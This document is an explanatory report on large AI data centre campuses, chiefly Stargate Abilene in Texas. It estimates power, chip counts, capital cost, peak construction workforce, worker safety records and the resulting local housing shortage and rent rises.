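# The staffing, maintenance and local infrastructure costs of large AI data centres

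## What a large AI cluster is made of and what hosting it involves

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. The largest sites in the United States can now draw more than 1,000 megawatts of electricity, enough for a city the size of San Diego. Each takes a few thousand workers and tens of billions of dollars to build. Developers build where they can get power, so many of these sites are far from any big city. Owners publish little about them, and much of the public data comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size, cost and progress of 96 such sites from satellite images, permits and company statements.

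### From chip to campus

The basic unit of an AI cluster is the AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). A server combines several chips with ordinary processors, memory and network equipment, and a rack is a tall cabinet that holds servers. Chips working on the same job exchange data constantly, so manufacturers pack them close together. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a standard product, is a rack that holds 72 GPUs. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the rack is a little over two metres tall, covers about half a square metre of floor and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in a conventional data centre draws about 10 kilowatts.

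All of that electricity turns into heat. Fans cannot remove it fast enough, so pumps push a liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, which carries it to equipment outdoors. There the operator either evaporates water in a cooling tower or runs air-cooled chillers, which work like large refrigerators and use far less water but more electricity. The racks are also heavy, so builders set them on concrete slabs instead of the raised floors of older data centres (Goldman and Rapp, 2026, *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center*).

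A large building holds hundreds of racks. Chillers or cooling towers stand beside it or on its roof, rows of backup generators, usually diesel, line its sides, and a nearby substation connects it to the grid. Several such buildings that share power, cooling and staff make up a campus. A cluster is a group of many chips on one fast network that can work on a single job. It may fill part of a building or a whole campus. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings with the same operator or hardware owner as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them, so a large entry in its tables is not always one large cluster.

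### IT power and facility power

The industry measures the size of a site by its power, in megawatts (a thousand kilowatts) or gigawatts (a thousand megawatts). According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), one gigawatt would serve around a million American homes.

Two different quantities go by the name of "capacity". IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computers alone. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses in the power equipment. Epoch AI puts the typical ratio at about 1.3:

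facility power = IT power × 1.3

A campus with 1 GW of facility power therefore has 1,000 ÷ 1.3, or about 770 MW, for its computers. The ratio varies with the owner and the climate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 1.2 for hyperscale operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is better evidence for a particular site. These are ratios of peak capacity, and a utility has to size its lines for the peak. Companies usually publish power usage effectiveness, which is an average over time (Google's was 1.09 in 2025). It is lower than the peak ratio because chillers use the most power on hot afternoons.

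Confusing IT power with facility power can make an estimate wrong by 40 per cent. The developer Vantage gives the capacity of its campus in Shackelford County, Texas, as 1.4 GW. This is IT power, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) converts to about 2 GW of facility power. Epoch AI estimates that average draw is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, so a 1 GW campus would draw an average of 600 to 800 MW over the year.

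### Stargate Abilene

The closest real match to a 1 GW campus with a good public record is Stargate Abilene, in Abilene, Texas. It is the flagship of Stargate, a $500 billion data centre programme of the AI developer OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investor SoftBank. The energy company Lancium provides the land and power infrastructure, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, and the data centre developer Crusoe constructs the buildings. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The plan is for eight buildings with 1.2 GW of facility power, or 824 MW of IT power. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, crews began clearing land at the end of May 2024, and the first building was fully running by late September 2025. On 10 September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW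 of IT power. Epoch AI projects from the pace of the earlier buildings that the last two will be running from 1 November 2026, but Oracle has given no date. OpenAI considered extending the site and decided against it. Microsoft took over the adjoining project, which consists of two more buildings with their own 900 MW power plant, as WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026) reported. That project is also in Abilene, but the 1.2 GW doesn't include it.

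### A campus of one gigawatt

The standard case here is a campus with 1 GW of facility power. It would be fourth in Epoch AI's ranking by IT power, just behind Abilene.

| | Working figure | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 1 GW | fixed |
| IT power | 770 MW | 700–830 MW |
| AI chips | 370,000 | 260,000–400,000 |
| Land | 700 acres (2.8 km²) | 180–750 acres |
| Capital cost | $30 billion | $30–50 billion |
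| of which land, buildings and utility works | $9 billion | $9–15 billion |

The chip count is based on the Abilene site, where Crusoe has disclosed 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs per building and each building has 103 MW of IT power. That is 2.06 kW per chip, including its share of the server, the network and other equipment in the hall. At that rate, 770 MW supports about 373,000 chips, in some 5,200 racks of 72. Abilene needs more cooling than the typical site. Epoch AI weighed six sources that put facility power at 139 to 190 MW per building and settled on 147 MW, which is 1.43 times the IT power. A 1 GW campus built the same way would have 700 MW for computers and 340,000 chips.

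Newer hardware lowers the count further. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein expect a rack of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, to draw 220 kW, and they assume that racks take 78 per cent of a site's power. On those assumptions, 1 GW feeds about 3,557 racks, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, a Chinese article on Nvidia's rising data centre costs. At 72 GPUs a rack, that makes about 256,000 chips. Each rack does about 3.5 times the work of its Blackwell predecessor, so the campus has more computing power despite having fewer chips. Published totals in "H100-equivalents" convert computing power into units of an older Nvidia chip, the H100. Abilene's 400,000 chips come to about a million H100-equivalents, so the larger figure overstates how many machines the site has to house or repair.

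Land is the least predictable item. The Abilene site covers 875 acres for 1.2 GW, or about 730 acres per gigawatt. The Shackelford County campus covers 1,200 acres for 2 GW, or 600 per gigawatt. The Stargate site in Saline Township, Michigan, has 1.4 GW on 250 acres (Obando, 2026, *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*), or fewer than 180 per gigawatt. One likely reason for the difference is power supply, since both Texas sites have on-site gas plants and the Michigan site relies on the local utility. Even for Abilene, the acreage depends on which boundary is used. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) gives 1,000 acres, and TechRepublic gives 1,400.

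For capital cost, the most widely quoted figure is the one that Epoch AI published in November 2025: $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion was computing hardware. Its current model, in *Methodology*, is cheaper. It has $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. Applied to 770 MW:

- servers and networks: 0.77 × $26 billion = $20 billion
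- buildings, land and utility works: 0.77 × $12 billion = $9 billion

The $29 billion total is close to the $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power that Epoch AI gives as typical. Abilene's listed cost of $31.2 billion comes from the same formula, so it is not an independent check. Chip prices allow a rough check. The 373,000 GPUs would cost $9 to $15 billion at the $25,000 to $40,000 each that Goldman and Rapp report, which leaves a plausible amount for the rest of the servers and the network.

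Other estimates run higher. In June 2026 Bernstein put a gigawatt of Vera Rubin capacity at $47.3 billion, with $32.3 billion for racks and $15 billion for everything else, and a gigawatt of Blackwell at about $40.5 billion, 卜 reports. The June figure for Vera Rubin assumes a steep rise in memory prices by 2027. By October Bernstein's range was $34.6 to $39.5 billion depending on the chip, with Vera Rubin at the top, according to 东方财富网's *海外研选* (2026), a Chinese summary of the research. In Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the figure at $50 billion with everything included. He was launching a product that promises to shorten delays, which look more expensive when the price per gigawatt is high. Still, hardware prices are rising. Nvidia has warned large customers of increases above 15 per cent on many systems shipping from early 2027,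 according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026). A 15 per cent increase would add $3 billion to a $20 billion hardware bill. Thirty billion dollars is a fair figure for a campus like Abilene, which is full of Blackwell chips, but $40 to $50 billion is safer for one that orders its computers in 2027.

Land, buildings and utility works are the smaller part of the bill, but a county planner will care more about them because they bring crews and lorries. Announcements do not always make clear which part of the bill they cover. The $16 billion announced for the 1.4 GW Michigan site probably excludes the chips. It would be far too little to include the computers, and the buildings and utility works alone would cost $13 to $21 billion at the rates above.

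### The four phases of a site's life

**Construction.** Crews prepare the ground, raise the shells and install electrical and cooling equipment. The Abilene site had around 3,000 workers in July 2025, according to Epoch AI. Much of the work requires more skilled tradespeople than a small town can supply, so many workers come from elsewhere and need housing. The roads have to carry commuter traffic as well as deliveries. The local authority has to inspect the work and answer emergency calls from a site with the daytime population of a small town.

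**Installation and commissioning.** Technicians bring in the racks, connect them to power, coolant and the network, and then test everything together. The workforce shifts from builders towards electricians, network technicians and test engineers. The site also starts to draw a lot of power, so the utility must have its lines and substation ready. Huang says it now takes four to five months from the arrival of equipment to the first useful output, according to Asianet Newsable. The first building at Abilene took about three months, from the first racks in June 2025 to full operation in late September. Nvidia hopes to cut the wait to about one month by assembling and testing larger units before they leave the supplier, which would also move some of the labour away from the host town.

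Once a data centre is operating, the payroll shrinks to technicians, facilities staff and security guards. A typical data centre has fewer than 200 local jobs, according to a US Chamber of Commerce figure that Goldman and Rapp quote. Demand for local services becomes smaller and steadier. The site needs electricity around the clock, some water, fire cover, and roads for contractors and spare parts. Staff must still be able to reach it in bad weather. Tom's Hardware reports that winter conditions disrupted liquid-cooling equipment at Abilene and took buildings offline for several days.

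**Hardware refresh.** Companies write off servers and network equipment over four to six years, while the buildings last much longer. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a site with 1 GW of IT power, capital included, at about $8.5 billion. That rises to $13 billion if the computers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Replacing the hardware can also require building work. Racks of Nvidia's Hopper generation needed about 40 kW, Blackwell racks need about 120 and the coming Kyber rack will need 600, according to the Czech news item *Nvidia Kyber navýší spotřebu racku na 75násobek aktuálního průměru*. An Abilene building that now feeds almost 700 racks could power only about 150 Kyber racks. The electricity supply to the building could stay the same, but electricians and pipefitters would have to rebuild much of the distribution inside it. Goldman and Rapp report that some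 experts think AI data centres are never really finished and will bring repeated waves of short-term jobs.

On a large campus, construction and operation overlap. In late September 2025, the first building at Abilene was running while workers were still fitting chillers to the third, and the larger of the site's two substations was incomplete. A host community can therefore face its heaviest construction traffic and a new industrial load on the grid in the same months.

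### Who pays for what

At Abilene, the companies split the capital cost. Lancium pays for the land and power infrastructure, for which it raised $600 million. Crusoe pays for the buildings and Oracle for the computers, which are by far the largest item. OpenAI pays to use the computing capacity. A hyperscale operator that owns and uses its own site pays all the capital costs itself, as well as electricity, maintenance and wages.

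The utility pays up front for new lines and generation, then recovers the money from its customers. The split between the data centre and other customers depends on the contract. Epoch AI reports that in Michigan the utility, DTE Energy, will supply all of the power, while the project finances a battery system to support it. The OpenAI and Oracle project at Abilene has its own 350 MW gas plant, which Oracle has described as a backup to the grid.

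Local government pays for any extra road repair, policing, fire cover and schooling that the project does not fund, and it often gives up revenue as well. Epoch AI sets sales tax at zero in its model of a typical American site, because most states exempt data centre equipment, and it allows for property tax abatements. Residents, who have no contract with any of these companies, face higher rents, heavier traffic and, in some places, higher electricity bills. In August 2026, *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt and McAfee, 2026) reported that data centres had set off a housing crisis in Abilene and that some residents were still asking when the promised benefits would arrive.

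## Estimating the construction workforce

Construction needs more workers than any later phase of a data centre's life, and the host county has to plan for these workers before contractors have hired most of them. The usual method is to convert the data centre's capacity in megawatts into person-years of labour, spread that labour over the construction schedule, and then allow for the peak in the number of workers.

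### From megawatts to workers

The most useful public coefficients come from CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a paper on skilled labour by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It assumes 5 person-years of on-site work per MW of data centre, 6 per MW of new power generation and 0.05 per MW of transmission. These totals include supervisors, engineers and office staff as well as the trades. For a 1 GW campus built in two years:

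- labour: 1,000 MW × 5 = 5,000 person-years
- average workforce: 5,000 ÷ 2 = 2,500
- peak headcount: 2,500 ÷ 0.6 = about 4,200

The last line assumes that the average workforce is 60 per cent of the peak. The average is lower because a site starts with a few earthmoving crews and ends with a few test teams. The 60 per cent is not a CSIS figure and needs checking against real sites.

Building a power plant on the site takes 6 person-years per MW, so a 350 MW gas plant like the one at Abilene takes 2,100 person-years. For a 1 GW campus that generated all of its own power, the plant would take 6,000 person-years, more than the data centre itself. Transmission for a campus of that size takes only 50 person-years, but CSIS does not say what length of line this covers, so a campus that needs a long new line would need a separate estimate from the utility.

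CSIS set these totals itself and then divided them among the trades. For data centres, it based the split on federal statistics for firms that build ordinary non-residential buildings. It does not say whether a "megawatt" means facility power or IT power. If it means IT power, the data centre needs only 770 × 5 = 3,850 person-years.

### Checking the estimate at Abilene

Abilene is the best place to test the coefficients because its owners and builders have published hours as well as headcounts. The builders reported 2.75 million hours on the first two buildings by May 2025, according to ENR's *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*. That is 1,375 person-years for 294 MW of facility power, or 4.7 per MW. This figure is close to the CSIS coefficient but excludes work done after May, when neither building was finished. The first was not fully running until late September.

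The total for the whole campus is much less kind to the coefficients. By late June 2026 workers had put in nearly 20 million hours, according to the Oracle executive Souders (2026), in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*. CSIS's figures would give:

- data centre: 1,200 MW × 5 = 6,000 person-years
- gas plant: 350 MW × 6 = 2,100 person-years
- total: 8,100 person-years, or 16.2 million hours

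So the site had already used almost a quarter more labour than the coefficients imply, with at least two of its eight buildings unfinished. Finishing them might take another 2 to 4 million hours, the equivalent of 4,000 people working 50-hour weeks for 10 to 20 weeks. That would bring the total to 11,000 to 12,000 person-years. Subtracting 2,100 for the gas plant leaves 7.4 to 8.3 person-years per MW of data centre.

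Even this may be too low, because the gas plant probably took less labour than the 2,100 person-years CSIS would predict. Using satellite images, Cleanview dates the construction of the turbines to the 13 months between December 2024 and January 2026. Fitting 2,100 person-years into that period would have required more than 1,900 full-time workers throughout. ENR counted only 2,785 people on the entire site in late July 2025, and most of them must have been working on the data centre. If the plant took almost no labour, the figure for the data centre would be close to 10 person-years per MW.

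A better working figure is therefore 8 person-years per MW of facility power, with a range of 5 to 10. This estimate is based on one campus, Abilene, and Oracle does not say whether the hours it reports include the technicians who install the computers. Abilene was built unusually fast, which tends to waste labour. But its contractors made much of the equipment off site, so a more conventional project could need more hours on site.

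The headcounts provide a check on the 60 per cent figure. After the builders' July figure, Oracle (2025) gave a daily count in a fact sheet. Crusoe gave another in a post reported in w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* (2025). Souders gave a later figure, as did another Oracle executive, Pitcock (2026), in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*.

| Date | Workers at Abilene | Source |
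|---|---|---|
| Late July 2025 | 2,785 on site | ENR |
| September 2025 | more than 6,400 on site daily | Oracle |
| November 2025 | 7,000 coming daily | w.media |
| March 2026 | more than 8,000 "to date" | Pitcock |
| June 2026 | up to 9,000 on site "to date" | Souders |

The jump between July and September is suspiciously large, and the two counts may not cover the same contractors. The last two counts could be totals of everyone who had ever worked there, but judging by the hours worked, they are probably close to a real peak. About 17 million of the 20 million hours fall in the 56 weeks after May 2025, or an average of about 6,200 people working 50 hours a week. Since the site had fewer than 3,000 people in July, it must have had well over 6,200 for much of the following winter and spring.

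A peak of 7,000 to 9,000 workers is a reasonable estimate. Work began in July 2024, so 10,000 person-years over 23 months is an average of 5,200 full-time workers, or 58 to 74 per cent of the peak. Sixty per cent is at the low, cautious end of that range. Full-time here means 2,000 hours a year, and crews at Abilene work more than that, so the ratio already allows for some overtime.

### How the schedule changes the peak

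Halving the schedule doubles the peak workforce for the same amount of work. The table applies the 60 per cent ratio to a 1 GW campus without its own power plant.

| Construction time | Peak at 5 person-years per MW | Peak at 8 person-years per MW |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2,800 | 4,400 |
| 2 years | 4,200 | 6,700 |
| 18 months | 5,600 | 8,900 |
| 1 year | 8,300 | 13,300 |

For two years, I would be wrong to pretend to much precision.

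The plausible ranges for labour and for the ratio give a peak workforce of 3,400 to 8,600. A rushed schedule also increases the total hours somewhat, because crews get in each other's way.

Other campuses show how much the size of the workforce depends on the pace of construction. At Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, about 4,000 people work in a typical week, according to The New York Times' *At Amazon’s biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*. Amazon hired four general contractors to build at the same time. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana had about 3,700 workers in March 2026, with a peak of 5,000 expected within a couple of months, although residents had heard the peak would be 8,000 (Goldman, 2026, *Meta’s $27 billion AI data center is causing chaos*). Meta enlarged the plan in July, and WWNO's *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project*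 (2026) put the new peak at around 7,500.

Hyperion is now due to have 5 GW of IT power, according to EIN Presswire's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. That is about 6 GW of facility power, which would take 30,000 person-years to build at CSIS's lower rate of 5 person-years per MW. If the workforce peaks at the announced 7,500, it would average about 4,500, and construction would take nearly seven years. At 8 person-years per MW, it would take more than ten. If Meta wants to finish sooner, it will need more workers than it has announced.

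The same check is useful for any announced peak. Pitcock expects 5,000 construction jobs at the Shackelford County campus and 2,500 to 3,000 at the Michigan campus. Shackelford, with 2 GW of facility power, would take over three years to build at CSIS's rate and more than five at Abilene's. Michigan would take about four years at CSIS's rate and about six at Abilene's.

Early forecasts have often been too low. At Abilene the builders expected a peak of nearly 5,000 workers, but the peak reached at least 7,000. In Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, Microsoft (2024) projected 3.4 million hours of work and 833 jobs at the peak. By March 2025 the site had 2,300 tradespeople a day, according to The Daily Reporter (2025), and Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* later gave a daily peak of more than 3,000. In a revised estimate, Microsoft (2025) projected 12.1 million hours and 2,960 peak jobs. Both estimates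 work out at about 4,085 hours per peak job, so Microsoft probably calculates the jobs figure from the hours, or the reverse.

Planners need to know whether a headcount is a total or a daily peak. At Mount Pleasant, nearly 10,000 people worked on the first facility over two years, according to Microsoft (2026). That is more than three times the daily peak, because workers in different trades come and go during the project. The total shows how many people earned a wage there, but planners need the daily peak to estimate demand for beds and traffic.

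Workers can also arrive quickly. The trade site Construction Owners describes contractors starting with more than 150 tradespeople in the first week and reaching 500 within two months. Oracle's New Mexico campus added more than 600 workers in July 2026, bringing the total to over 2,700 (Pitcock, 2026, *Project Jupiter*).

### Trades and stages

Equipment operators and labourers first level the ground and dig trenches. Concrete crews pour the foundations while electricians lay conduit underground. Ironworkers and crane operators then put up the frame. At Abilene, the steel arrived within three months, and crews enclosed each of the first two buildings in less than eight weeks.

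In the next stage, which is the busiest, electricians, pipefitters and welders install the power and cooling equipment. Each Abilene building has four data halls. Each hall took about ten months from start to switching on, and crews worked in several halls at once. Electricians and pipefitters stay on for commissioning. On a campus with eight buildings these stages overlap, so one trade will rarely leave the county before the next arrives.

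CSIS allows 1,800 electrician-hours per MW, or 0.9 person-years, which is 18 per cent of its total labour estimate. It gives 200 to 400 hours for the same electrical load in a traditional office building. Staffing at Abilene suggests that 1,800 hours is too low. In July 2025 the electrical contractor Rosendin employed more than 1,200 of the 2,785 people on site, or 43 per cent. Its workforce there later peaked at about 1,800 craft workers, according to the construction journalist Larry Bernstein (2026), in *Crusoe Energy’s West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration*. That is 1,500 per gigawatt. CSIS's hours, spread over two years with the same 60 per cent ratio of average to peak workforce, give a peak of 750 per gigawatt. Not everyone on Rosendin's payroll is an electrician, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

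The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, the main electrical union, says electrical work accounts for 45 to 70 per cent of data centre construction costs, as Fore (2026) reported in *A dire electrician shortage is a 'life or death' threat*. CSIS's 18 per cent is a share of hours, not costs, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict. The cost of an electrical contract can include transformers, switchgear, generators, batteries and cable as well as labour.

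On a 1 GW campus with $9 billion of land, buildings and utility works, the union's figure for the electrical share would come to $4 to $6 billion. CSIS's 1.8 million electrician-hours would cost $180 million at an assumed $100 an hour for wages, benefits and other employment costs. Twice as many hours would cost $360 million. Nearly all of the union's figure must therefore be equipment, materials and other contract costs. Where the owner buys the equipment itself, as Crusoe did at Abilene, the electrical contractor's share of the bill will be smaller.

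Electricians matter most because they are hard to replace and almost all the other work depends on them. An apprenticeship takes four to five years, and some of the work legally requires a licence. Pumps, chillers and computers cannot be tested without power, so a missing electrical crew can delay every other trade. Fore reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called the shortage of electricians the biggest problem slowing the company's data centre expansion in the United States.

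### Ways to build faster

A crew working 60 hours a week needs a third fewer people than one working 40 if it gets as much done per hour, but tired crews usually get less done. Adding a night shift avoids some of that fatigue and lets two crews use the same hall, but it requires more workers and more housing. Workers at Hyperion do 12-hour shifts and heavy machinery runs around the clock, according to Goldman. Work at Abilene also continues day and night, according to the software company Bentley.

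Construction workers who move into data centres earn up to 30 per cent more, according to *Construction workers are earning up to 30% more* (Paoli, 2025). Near Washington, union electricians earn about $59.50 an hour once they finish their training, or more than $120,000 a year, and overtime or a foreman's job can bring that close to $200,000, Fore reports. Electricians in Abilene were leaving for sites that paid at least three times as much, according to a CNBC report cited in Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026).

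Developers can afford to pay a premium for labour. At $100 an hour, 8,000 person-years cost $1.6 billion, or about 5 per cent of a $30 billion campus. A 30 per cent premium adds $480 million. Epoch AI's estimate of yearly costs implies that a finished 1 GW campus costs about $18 million a day, so the premium pays for itself if it shortens construction by about four weeks. A local builder or a school that needs an electrician doesn't have this reason to match the premium.

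Rosendin made 60 per cent of Abilene's electrical infrastructure off site, through a subsidiary in McKinney, Texas, according to Larry Bernstein. Off-site work also sped up construction of the walls. ENR gives a rate of 15 to 20 panels a day for the first two buildings, so 672 panels would take seven to nine working weeks. In BD+C's *What hyperscale data centers teach the construction industry*, a contractor says crews cut this time to as little as seven days.

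The savings in labour are harder to estimate. On one Texas project, 25 factory-built electrical rooms saved an estimated 15,000 hours on site, or 600 hours a room, according to BriefGlance's *DPR Construction Taps New Leaders to Tame AI-Fueled Building Boom*. If a 1 GW campus used one such room per megawatt, it would save 300 person-years, about 4 per cent of the total. Other modules would add to this saving, but a developer's promise of prefabrication does not justify halving the workforce estimate. The 20 million hours at Abilene already reflect extensive prefabrication.

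Rosendin's workers in West Texas come from 37 states. Keeping them together helps on a campus of near-identical buildings, because a crew can finish one hall and repeat the job in another. DPR Construction, which manages the Abilene site, moves crews between halls this way. Its preconstruction lead told ENR that this increases the need for labour because several crews work at once.

### What goes wrong

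A crowded site is difficult to supervise. At Abilene, DPR managed 60 subcontractors, and the other main contractors had another 30. Rosendin alone committed 180 supervisors. When the team had to swap some equipment, the change could have caused a 154-day delay. Office staff from several companies, 84 people in all, cut the delay to 28 days.

Commissioning suffers most from delays because it comes last. If the electricians finish late, the test engineers must work faster or miss the opening date. The consultancy magazine ThinkSet links labour shortages to higher costs, delays and disputes. Bloomberg reported that Oracle had moved some completion dates for OpenAI's data centres from 2027 to 2028, partly because of labour shortages, but Oracle told Fore that its projects were on schedule. The Abilene campus is also slightly late. The builders expected to switch on the whole campus in mid-2026,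 but Oracle had received six of the eight buildings by September. How much of that delay was due to labour is not public.

The fullest account of injuries at Abilene is *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*, an investigation for TIME by Chow (2026). He used files from the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, along with two lawsuits, emergency call logs and interviews with three workers.

The OSHA files describe three accidents in 2025 that broke workers' legs:

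- On 23 May an excavator pinned a man who was helping to guide it. OSHA fined DPR $5,674 for inadequate training, then withdrew the fine and the citation in a settlement.
- About a week later, 1,400 pounds of glass panels fell on a worker. His employer told OSHA that the crew had been "in a rush".
- On 28 July a jack slipped and knocked a man off a ladder. OSHA found the equipment unsafe and fined the subcontractor $21,000, later reduced to $13,000.

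The sheriff's office logged 14 emergency calls from the site after December 2024, including calls about a possible heat stroke and a foot run over by a machine. One electrician described 60-hour weeks in extreme heat and said the company took away handheld fans. Another said standards of work were lower than on other sites. A delivery driver injured by a concrete chute is suing DPR, which denies causing the injury. The other lawsuit concerns the neighbouring site, where different contractors are working.

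Oracle says its own review did not support the central claims. Souders says that the site has had no work-related deaths, that its rate of recorded incidents is about 2.5 times lower than the industry benchmark, and that some emergency calls were for personal health problems. A worker died on the site in October 2025. DPR said the death was unrelated to working conditions, but the police told Chow they could not confirm that before the autopsy results.

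None of these records gives a reliable injury rate. The emergency logs omit the driver's accident, so they are incomplete. Many workers have signed non-disclosure agreements. Oracle declined to show Chow the data behind its comparison, which relies on injuries that employers record themselves. A peer-reviewed 2004 study estimated that official logs missed 33 to 69 per cent of work-related injuries and illnesses. The industry benchmark also relies on employers' records, so Oracle's ratio could still be right if Abilene's contractors report injuries as fully as others in the industry.

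Individual cases are also a poor guide to a site's safety because the workforce is so large. Twenty million hours is 10,000 person-years, so even one recordable injury a year per 100 full-time workers would have produced 100 injuries. Three serious accidents could happen at a site that is safer than average or at one that is more dangerous. To find out which it has, a county could ask for the contractors' injury logs and hours every month as a condition of its tax agreement.

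## Housing the workers and getting them to the site

Construction workers who live too far away to drive in each day need a bed nearby for months at a time. The number of beds is a simple product:

beds needed = peak headcount × share of workers from beyond commuting distance

A 1 GW campus built in two years needs about 6,700 construction workers at its peak. The share who need somewhere to stay depends on how many tradespeople already live within about an hour's drive. If a city of 130,000, roughly the size of Abilene, has 60,000 workers, 5 per cent of them in construction, and the campus can hire a third of those, it gets 1,000 local workers. The other 5,700, or 85 per cent, need accommodation. A town of 10,000 might supply 100 workers, which leaves 6,600 to house.

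Figures from Abilene give some support for the 85 per cent. KACU's *Community organizers want more done to address Abilene housing shortage* (2026) reports that about 6,000 workers had moved there to build Stargate by February 2026. Crusoe had counted 7,000 people coming to the site each day the previous November. The comparison is rough, because the 6,000 could be a rounded count of the whole workforce.

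The next step is to subtract existing beds. The table uses an assumed one home for every 2.5 residents, with 40 per cent of homes rented and 7 per cent of those vacant. Two workers share each rented home, and half of the vacant homes and half of the hotel rooms are left for other people. The city has 2,500 hotel rooms and 300 free caravan pitches, and the town has 200 rooms and 50 pitches. A planner should replace these assumptions with local counts.

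| | Town of 10,000 | City of 130,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Beds needed | 6,600 | 5,700 |
| Beds in vacant rentals | 110 | 1,460 |
| Hotel rooms | 100 | 1,250 |
| Caravan pitches | 50 | 300 |
| Shortfall | 6,300 | 2,700 |

The city has enough beds if the workforce peaks at 3,400, the low end of the plausible range, but is about 4,600 short if it peaks at 8,600. The town is at least 3,000 beds short in either case, and the estimate of 110 beds in its rentals is probably too high. In the 18 rural counties around Abilene, only 8.7 per cent of homes are in multi-unit buildings, compared with 25.6 per cent in Texas as a whole, according to WCTCOG's *Regional Housing Study 2025* (2025), a survey by the area's council of governments.

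Planners also have to add up the workers needed for all the large projects in the same commuting area. Meta is already building around Cheyenne, Wyoming, and the county's planning director, Justin Arnold, expects another 7,500 to 10,000 workers for a campus called Project Jade and several hundred for a solar farm (Madison, 2026, *Massive 5,600-Worker Man Camp Proposed For Cheyenne's South Side*).

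### What happened in Abilene

Abilene was short of homes before the builders came. Gene Reed, the head of the Abilene Housing Authority, puts the earlier shortage at about 5,600 units, according to *How the AI Boom Sparked a Housing Crisis in One Texas City* (Chow, 2026). The number probably comes from an April 2023 report by PadSplit, which KACU cites for a shortage of more than 5,000. PadSplit rents out single rooms, so it has an interest in reporting a large shortage. PadSplit's *Abilene Affordable Housing Report* (2023) also counted 23 building permits in the year to date. That looks low, because the city issued an average of 58 permits a month for single-family homes in 2025, according to *Taylor County Rents* (2026), a monthly analysis by the local estate agents Barnett & Hill.

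The market was tight, even if the exact number is doubtful. The Real Estate Center at Texas A&M University, using data up to 2018, had already found that demand for houses was spilling over into apartments. The Texas Tribune reports that Abilene has three universities and an air force base, Dyess, whose coming expansion will bring in more people.

By the winter of 2025–26 the motels and caravan parks were full, and several people told Chow that data centre workers were living in their cars. Reed's agency gives poor households rent vouchers, which generally expire after 90 days. In earlier years about 80 per cent of clients found a home in time, but by early 2026 closer to 50 per cent did. One obstacle is a federal limit on rents. Michael Prado, who finds homes for people in a local shelter, told Hunt and McAfee that for some families he can't go above $1,020 a month for a one-bedroom home,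 bills included. He used to need just over a month to house someone and now sometimes needs six months.

The shortage also affected people who had never needed help with housing. In June 2026 Abilene Christian University said more than 100 incoming students had nowhere to live, and it planned to reopen a hall of residence it had meant to demolish. One tenant told Hunt and McAfee that his landlord had refused to renew his lease so he could let the house on Airbnb for $7,000 a month.

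The best-known figure for rents, which Chow took from the property site Zillow, is an average of $2,395 a month, up $1,000 in a year. It overstates the rise for any particular home. Zillow's *Abilene, TX rental market* (2026), dated 3 February, gives a headline average of $2,295, also up $1,000. That average covers only 110 advertised homes, from studios to large houses, so a few extra houses can change it a lot. Zillow's monthly series rises from $1,995 in January to $2,395 in February.

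Other series cover apartments separately from houses or break rents down by home size. RentHop's *Average Rent in Abilene, TX* (2026) gives rents by number of bedrooms, and CoStar's *Abilene, Texas, posts second-fastest apartment rent growth in US* (2026) covers apartments only. Barnett & Hill use local listings.

| Series | Homes covered | Change in asking rent |
|---|---|---|
| Zillow, February 2026 | all types and sizes | up 77% in a year |
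| Barnett & Hill | all types and sizes | up 48% during 2025 |
| RentHop, June 2026 | one bedroom | up 35% in a year |
| RentHop, June 2026 | three bedrooms | up 60% in a year |
| CoStar, August 2026 | apartments | up 14% in a year, 23% since the Stargate announcement |

Asking rents have risen by roughly a quarter for apartments since January 2025, and by perhaps half for family houses. These figures don't show what long-standing tenants pay. House rents probably rose more because crews share houses. Three workers in a three-bedroom house at Zillow's average rent of $2,450 pay about $820 each, which an electrician on a data centre can easily afford, while a local family has to pay the full rent itself.

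The timing suggests that construction caused most of the jump in rents. Abilene rents rose 4.7 per cent a year from 2015 to 2024 and then 48 per cent in 2025, according to Barnett & Hill. The stock of homes for sale tracked the wider region, which includes Dallas and Fort Worth, until January 2025 and then fell behind. In October 2025 the median rental in Abilene found a tenant in 7 days, compared with 36 across the region. But the stock of rentals dropped below the regional level after November 2022, well before work on Stargate began. Stargate is also not the only project in the area, since Vantage is building its campus in neighbouring Shackelford County.

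The evidence on homelessness is thinner. Rosten Callarman, who runs the local branch of the housing charity Habitat for Humanity, told Chow that families had begun to appear in homeless encampments after landlords doubled their rent. He said he had to assume a connection with the data centre. Prado isn't sure the data centre is to blame.

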